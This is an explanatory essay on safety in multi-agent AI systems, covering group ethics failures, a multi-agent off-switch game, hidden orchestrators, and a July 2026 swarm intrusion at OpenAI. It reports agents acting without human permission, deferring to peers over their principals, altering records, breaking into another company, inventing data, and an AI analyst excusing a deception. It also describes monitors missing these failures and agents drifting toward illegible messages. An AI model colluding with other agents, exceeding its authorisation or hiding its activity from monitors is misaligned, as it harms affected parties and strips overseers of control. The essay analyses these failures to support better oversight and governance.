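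Shen and colleagues propose two causes. First, dividing the task narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering ethics. Second, the aligned agents failed to correct the others, who ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. Some agents added caveats to a bad plan when they could have rejected it. In the bank's case, the objections led the organisation to add paperwork for defending the scheme to regulators, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

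Huang and colleagues saw similar deference in their simulations. Once one agent appeared to have authority, later agents dropped plans that met the required standards and followed the plan it favoured.

One of the software examples looks more like a mistake than a moral failure. An agent wrote in the documentation that the news program would minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the most suspicious articles first. Of the 50 recommended articles, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. Better coordination might have fixed this without changing the agents' values. In another run, however, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and another agent, which had written a more balanced program, approved it.

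### Agents that accept correction one by one

Developers also want to be able to stop their agents. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a well-known argument for why an agent might allow this. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Suppose it thinks the action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which outcome will occur and always chooses well, waiting is worth 6 on average, because they will stop any action that would do harm. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait, as long as it trusts their judgement enough.

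*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are individually corrigible can form a group that is not corrigible. In the paper, an agent is individually corrigible if, with all the other agents switched off, waiting for a human's decision is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, and if in every Nash equilibrium waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

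In an illustration from another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. System A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the mirror image:

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| A switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B is off, A gets a higher payoff by waiting for permission than by acting without it (5 against 4), so each system is corrigible on its own. But if A expects B to act, A does better by acting too (3 against 2). Both systems acting without permission is therefore an equilibrium, although both would do better if both waited.

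The problem can arise without rivalry between countries. The published paper describes two advertising agents at one firm that share a manager and profits. Each expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. Either agent would ask the manager before launching if it worked alone, but when they work together, each worries that if it asks, the manager will run only the other campaign. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking.

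That example depends on a small margin, since each agent working alone values waiting at 0.49 and acting at 0.48. It also depends on a manager who sometimes chooses badly. If the agents believed the manager always picked the best option, waiting could never hurt them, because it only gives the manager more options.

Agrawal and colleagues also find that individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group, however many there are, if the combined value of their actions is always the sum of the separate values. The fee and the hourly retries in the billing program break this condition, because each changes what the other costs the customer. Even a small fixed bonus for acting together can make an agent stop waiting.

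The proof shows that groups can fail in this way, but not how often they will. The agents in the model choose once, simultaneously and without talking, and nobody tested language models. Communication could help agents agree to wait. The earlier *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) works out what an agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible, even when it faces an adversary. This gives one reason for more hope, since developers might be able to encourage such beliefs.

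### Orchestrators that the other agents cannot see

Whether agents can see who is in charge might also affect how safely a group behaves. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The other agents received the hidden orchestrator's edits as anonymous updates to "team policy". In 180 runs, the groups discussed a scenario in which an automated system made increasingly abusive demands on people living together. In another 185, they reviewed a software specification, usually one with three planted errors.

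Agents could speak publicly or write private notes. Fukui combined the share of private notes with counts of certain protective and sexual words into a "dissociation index". When all the agents had detailed ethical instructions, the index was almost one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader. Hidden orchestrators wrote 44% of their output as private notes, compared with 22% for visible leaders. Workers who did not know about the orchestrator wrote 11% privately, compared with 6% for agents in leaderless groups.

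Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration distorts the agents' internal states in ways that tests of their output miss. The evidence for this is weak. The orchestrator's prompt said that its statements were not directly visible to the members, which gave it a good reason to speak less in public. The workers may have reacted to the anonymous policy updates. The index counts words and types of message, and nobody has validated it as a measure of internal states. Fukui acknowledges this, and also that the study tested only one model and did not plan the comparison between orchestrators and workers in advance.

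The study did not find that hidden orchestrators made the work worse. All 125 reviews of a faulty specification caught at least one planted error, and the groups caught each of the three errors at least 98% of the time. The task was too easy to show a difference, and the keyword scoring also counted an error as caught in all 60 reviews of a specification that had none. A harder task with human scoring could show whether hiding the orchestrator matters for safety.

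### The case for groups

Agents in a group can catch each other's mistakes, but whether this makes the group safer than a single agent can depend on how many of them must object to stop a plan. Suppose each of five agents has an independent 30% chance of noticing that a plan is harmful, and objects if it does. If one objection is enough, the group stops the plan 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agent. If three agents must object, the group stops it only 16% of the time and is less safe than a single agent.

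In the consultancies, other agents could work around one that objected. A binding veto would prevent this, but it would also block some harmless plans. If five agents each independently object to 5% of harmless plans, letting any one of them stop the work would block 23% of those plans. A veto also helps less when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to miss the same problems.

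The results for Opus 4.5 are the best evidence that safe behaviour can carry over from single agents to groups. In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, single agents running Opus 4.5 scored about the same on ethics as before, while organisations improved so much that they nearly caught up. So training can reduce the problem, though it's unclear which part of the training helped. On the news task, single agents and organisations improved equally, so the gap remained.

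Some of the failures may also come from badly designed teams. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles tended to continue their own job when they should have asked for clarification, and that groups did worst when their assignments were moderately ambiguous. To reduce such failures, an orchestrator could copy the ethical limits into every assignment, or a separate agent could check the finished proposal. Shen and colleagues say in their introduction that simple reviews did not close the gap, but they report no results from those tests. They accept that other arrangements could make groups more aligned than single agents.

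The most basic objection is that the group may not be the cause. The single agents in Shen and colleagues' study worked on the whole task at once. A single agent given the same narrow subtasks one at a time might also have overlooked the ethical limit.

### Separating the group from the division of work

Few developers publish tests of groups. By Anderson's account in August 2026, Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in companies' system cards (the reports they publish with new models), apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. To find out what makes a group less safe, an experiment would need at least these five set-ups:

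| Set-up | What the model can read at each step |
|---|---|
| One agent with the whole task | The full request and all work so far |
| One agent given the subtasks in turn | The current subtask and its own earlier work |
| Separate agents without messages | One subtask |
| Separate agents with messages | One subtask and what other agents write |
| Separate agents with messages and the full request | The full request, one subtask and what other agents write |

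All five should use the same model, total budget and ethical instructions. Shen and colleagues tested the whole task with one agent and with groups that exchanged messages, so any difference between the two could have several possible causes.

If a single agent behaves worse when given the subtasks one at a time, the problem does not require a group. If behaviour gets worse only when separate agents cannot read each other's work, the likely cause is missing information, which a single agent would also lack if it started every subtask with an empty context. If exchanging messages makes behaviour worse still, the agents are probably deferring to each other or excluding those that object. If a group behaves worse than one agent even when every member has the full request, working as a group is itself the cause.

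Knowing the cause matters because each cause has a different remedy. If the agents lack information, the remedy is to state the limits in every assignment and have someone review the combined result. In the billing example, that reviewer would have to read the retries, the fee and the weekly email together. If the agents ignore objections, the reviewer would also need the power to stop the release.

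## Overseeing systems in which models write for models

Whoever reviews the retries, the fee and the weekly email together can at least read them. When a model works out a plan in a single call, most of the work happens in numbers that nobody can read directly. But when an orchestrator gives part of a plan to a subagent, it has to put that part into words, which a person or another model can check before the subagent acts. The scaffold can also restrict each agent's tools, so that the subagent looking for affected customers can read the records but not change them. By this argument, a group of agents is easier to oversee than one large model doing the same job.

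Agents also write out their reasoning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, calls this text one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. It is an imperfect record, because a model can write one plan and act on another. But a model cannot solve some tasks without writing certain steps down. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders could learn the agents' goals only because the agents had written them down.

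The argument is sound as long as people can keep up with the text, and that case also shows how hard this can be.

### What it cost to understand one swarm

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. They also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which reduced to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Analysing this material took roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI model usage.

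A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, to read a transcript of three million tokens. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than a century if each were that long. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the main findings. The investigators did not have time to read all of it.

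The cost is about $300 per transcript, so examining 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, because the investigators searched the same records many times for different kinds of behaviour. But they already knew that an attack had happened and roughly when. Someone watching a live system doesn't know either of these things and must also decide in time to stop an attack.

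### From an outcome back to its cause

To test how well they could trace messages, the investigators picked 100 at random. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and six more to their likely authors. They needed nearly complete records to do this. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion and which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they had not yet discovered that agents had altered some records.

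Even with the fuller set, they could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, so nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if those agents had continued.

The cause of a failure can also be hard to spot even when every step is readable. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created a file whose name suggested that it held the list, but the file was empty, so a monitor checking it for false sentences would have found none. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people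 repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Better records would help in cases like these, but not with the billing program, where no single step caused the overcharging. Even a perfect log could show only which changes combined to produce it.

### Harm that no single record shows

A monitor that reads one agent's log at a time would not flag any of the billing changes. Group-level monitoring pools the agents' logs and looks for patterns across them.

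Suppose 500 agents share a storage service, and in a normal hour each has a 1% chance of opening a folder unrelated to its task. About five agents will do so each hour, and more than 12 would be rare. If 25 do so in the same hour, a monitor that counts across the group would give a clear warning, even though each agent has done only one slightly odd thing. A person or a model still needs to investigate, because the cause may be harmless. Copies of a model behave alike, so one misleading line in a manual could send 100 of them to the same folder.

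Other group-level checks map which agents influence which, or look for prices that move together. These checks are harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company sees only its own logs. In a marketplace, for example, each seller may have full records of its own agents, but only the marketplace's operator can see that the sellers' prices are rising together.

### Messages that people cannot readily follow

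The first message on the main board at OpenAI was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking for ideas because the bug it was supposed to exploit produced output that the rest of the target program never used. Wijk and colleagues found such messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often understood them at once, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

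The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of the founder's successor, which had handed out many of the assignments. The messages were in unencrypted, abbreviated English, yet expert readers misread the name of one of the swarm's chief organisers.

Reid and colleagues expect that agents may drift further from ordinary language, because shorter messages cost less and training rewards whatever gets the task done. They cite the system card for Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to write illegible reasoning after training for performance. They advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of the training reward, so that models do not learn to hide what the monitors look for.

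An operator can require a plain summary with every message between agents, although the summary may not match what the agents are doing. A more direct safeguard is to test whether human reviewers can understand the agents' records. The operator gives reviewers the records of some finished jobs, asks them to work out what happened and where they could have intervened, and measures how often they are right and how long they take. If reviewers need a week to understand an hour of work, humans are not usefully overseeing the system, even if its logs are complete.

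### Monitors that share the agents' errors

Overseers can try to handle both volume and jargon by having models do the reading, as the investigators did, but the investigators describe their AI analysts as often unreliable. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. An early search for deception missed the altered records that a later search found.

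The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless description. The analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had the board's approval, even though the board was the group carrying out the attack.

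GPT-5.6 Sol had also run some of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without it.

The message counts and the traced messages are fairly reliable, because people could check samples of them. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people deserves more caution, because it depends on searches by a model that described at least one deception too leniently.

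### Whose orders an agent should follow

The second analyst's excuse raises the question of whether other agents can authorise anything. Reid and colleagues use the word "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent's authority comes from its principal, and it cannot pass on more than it has. If A₀ is the set of actions that the principal allowed, and A₁ to Aₖ are the sets that each later agent in the chain passed on, then the last agent may do only what lies in all of them:

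A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Suppose the programmer allows the orchestrator to change the billing code and use test data, but the orchestrator then tells a subagent to try the repair on the live database. The subagent should refuse, because the programmer never gave the orchestrator that permission. Approval from any number of other agents would not change this, because agents can narrow the programmer's permissions but not extend them.

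An agent outside the chain can offer information or ask for help. The agent it contacts may respond if the action is within its own permissions and serves its task, but it should not treat the request as an order. Many agents on OpenAI's board did treat such requests as orders, perhaps because of their training in teamwork. One agent that was asked to risk its own run reasoned that "we should obey collective".

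Agents should treat requests to stop differently from requests to act. Wrongly obeying a peer's request to wait usually just causes a delay, but wrongly obeying a request to delete a file can do lasting damage. An agent could therefore pause and ask its principal when a peer objects, though a hostile agent could exploit this to hold up the work.

Models are poorly prepared to apply these rules by themselves. According to Reid and colleagues, developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The remedy is for software outside the model to check the permission before each important action, not just once at the start. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on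 servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only on the first day, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

### Who answers for the result

Fines and dismissal can't deter an agent, so responsibility has to rest with people and organisations. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who owns the system, who approves its actions and who maintains its safeguards. In the billing example, the person who approved the release would answer for the overcharging, even though no subagent made an obvious mistake.

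This arrangement fails if nobody can connect an agent with the person responsible for it. That can happen when several agents share a login, as they did at OpenAI, or when one agent works for several people and the log does not record whose task it was doing. The arrangement is also unfair if the responsible person can approve an agent's actions but cannot stop it, withdraw its access or undo what it did.

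When agents from several companies each act reasonably but together cause harm, there may be no single company whose contribution was decisive. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide who should pay.

### How well the remedies are supported

Logging has the strongest evidence, because nobody could have reconstructed the attack without logs. But a log that covered only approved channels would not have included the board, so operators also have to isolate agents from each other in any service they share, or monitor it for messages that shouldn't be there. The level of detail in logs also matters. OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them before they could work out who had influenced whom.

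Messages between agents are easier to check if they follow a fixed form. Reid and colleagues imagine a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A compulsory field for the departure airport would have prevented this, but it would not help if the chatbot filled in the wrong airport.

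Verifying who sent a message does not establish that the sender has the right to give orders. At least 19 agents on OpenAI's board published keys for signing messages, and they sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the total. Nobody outside the board had issued the keys, so a valid signature did not show that the sender had this right. For signatures to show authority, the operator has to issue the keys, link each one to an agent and a responsible person, and have the scaffold check signatures before messages reach the model.

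On the open internet, nobody can do this for everyone. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. An agent that counts how many others agree with a claim may be counting one person many times.

Training agents to distrust orders from outside approved channels is promising but largely untested. The closest evidence comes from changing agents' instructions. A short warning stopped most self-spreading ideas in one experiment, and restoring OpenAI's product instructions and scaffold made break-ins far rarer. Neither result shows that training would have a similar effect or that the effect would last under pressure. An approved channel can still carry a bad order if the orchestrator has been misled.

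Monitors from another model family should miss somewhat different things, though different families share many errors. The AI Village agents came from several companies, yet all believed the contact list existed. An operator can measure the benefit by planting known faults in real records and counting how many each monitor misses and how many both miss. Having a model from another company reread a sample of the Hugging Face records would similarly show how much GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked.

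Testing whole groups of models addresses the problem most directly. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with simulations, then exposing the system to real consequences in stages. The 2026 report adds deliberate faults, such as a missing subagent or a corrupted result, to see whether the group contains the error or makes it worse.

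Such tests soon take a lot of computing time. If each agent can be in one of three states, ten agents have about 59,000 possible combinations and 20 have about 3.5 billion. The same starting point can also lead to different results by chance. To be 95% confident that a group fails in fewer than 1% of runs, a developer needs about 300 independent runs without a failure, and each run may involve many agents working for hours. The result can also go out of date when the models change or new agents join.

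### Should large swarms be banned?

If people can follow only a few agents, the simplest policy is to ban large swarms. The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. Four agents form six pairs, 45 form 990, and the 1,200 on OpenAI's board formed almost 720,000. A ban would also be easier to enforce than a vague duty to supervise, because an inspector can count agents.

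How many agents one person can oversee depends on how many of their actions need a person's attention, however. If each agent takes a actions an hour, a share s of them needs human review, and a person can review c an hour, then one person can oversee

c/(a × s)

agents. With 100 actions per agent and 20 reviews an hour, reviewing everything would take five people for each agent. If only 1% of actions need review, one person can oversee 20 agents. But this works only if the software that selects the 1% picks the right actions, and a monitor that shares the agents' blind spots may not.

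Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but the controls they describe amount to a different approach, governing the environment that the agents share. Its operator can limit how many agents run and how much they spend, shut them down after a set time, delay large transactions so that people can object, and pause everything when a group-level alarm goes off. Reid and colleagues compare agreements between organisations to the rules for international flights. Planes can routinely fly from Sydney to Singapore because the two national regulators follow a shared framework.

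The comparison is encouraging, but aviation had decades to develop its rules, and OpenAI failed to prevent the July 2026 attack even though it controlled the whole environment. A ban on swarms might not have prevented it, because OpenAI believed it was running thousands of separate agents. An effective limit would have to be based on the total number of agents that can reach a shared service, whatever the operator intends them to do.

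Limiting how many models can work together, and raising the limit as operators prove they can oversee more, seems better than either a permanent ban or no limit. An operator could start with a small group, plant faults in its work, and enlarge the group only while reviewers keep catching the faults in time. This would slow some valuable work, including efforts as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It also relies on operators to test themselves honestly, unless an outsider checks the tests.

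### Who is able to act

The Gradient Institute's two reports differ mainly in whose agents they cover. The one from 2025 deals with a single organisation that controls all its agents. It lists six ways in which such a group can fail:

- errors that spread from agent to agent
- misunderstood messages
- similar models failing in the same way
- agents conforming to a wrong consensus
- false assumptions about what other agents know or will do
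- goals that conflict even inside one organisation.

It explains how to look for these failures and estimate how likely they are, and leaves each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable and what to do about them.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the second report in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. This report adds remedies and extends the analysis to agents of different organisations. For each setting, it asks who is in a position to act:

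| Setting | Who can act | What they can do | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Inspect, test, restrict or stop any agent | Reliable ways to test whole groups; few organisations share their failures |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared environment | Keep shared logs, test together, allow time to cancel a deal | No participant can inspect the others' agents; suppliers use incompatible standards |
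| The open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, and groups that adopt voluntary standards | Give agents few powers and treat strangers as untrusted | No widely trusted issuer of agent identities; nobody can halt a failure that crosses many platforms |

The table shows why a company cannot solve the whole problem by supervising its own agents well. It also gives governments a list of gaps that no company can close. The reports are less useful for choosing between remedies, because they list options and leave organisations to weigh the benefits and drawbacks.

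The July attack also fits poorly into this scheme. The department's summary, also called *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), says that the main concern within one organisation is "whether your agents work well together". OpenAI's agents all belonged to one organisation, and they did damage by working well together. The 2026 report also assumes that an organisation chooses to operate in a shared or open environment. OpenAI had made no such choice when its agents reached the internet and broke into another company. An organisation that places itself in the first row of the table therefore has to test whether its agents can reach systems outside the organisation.
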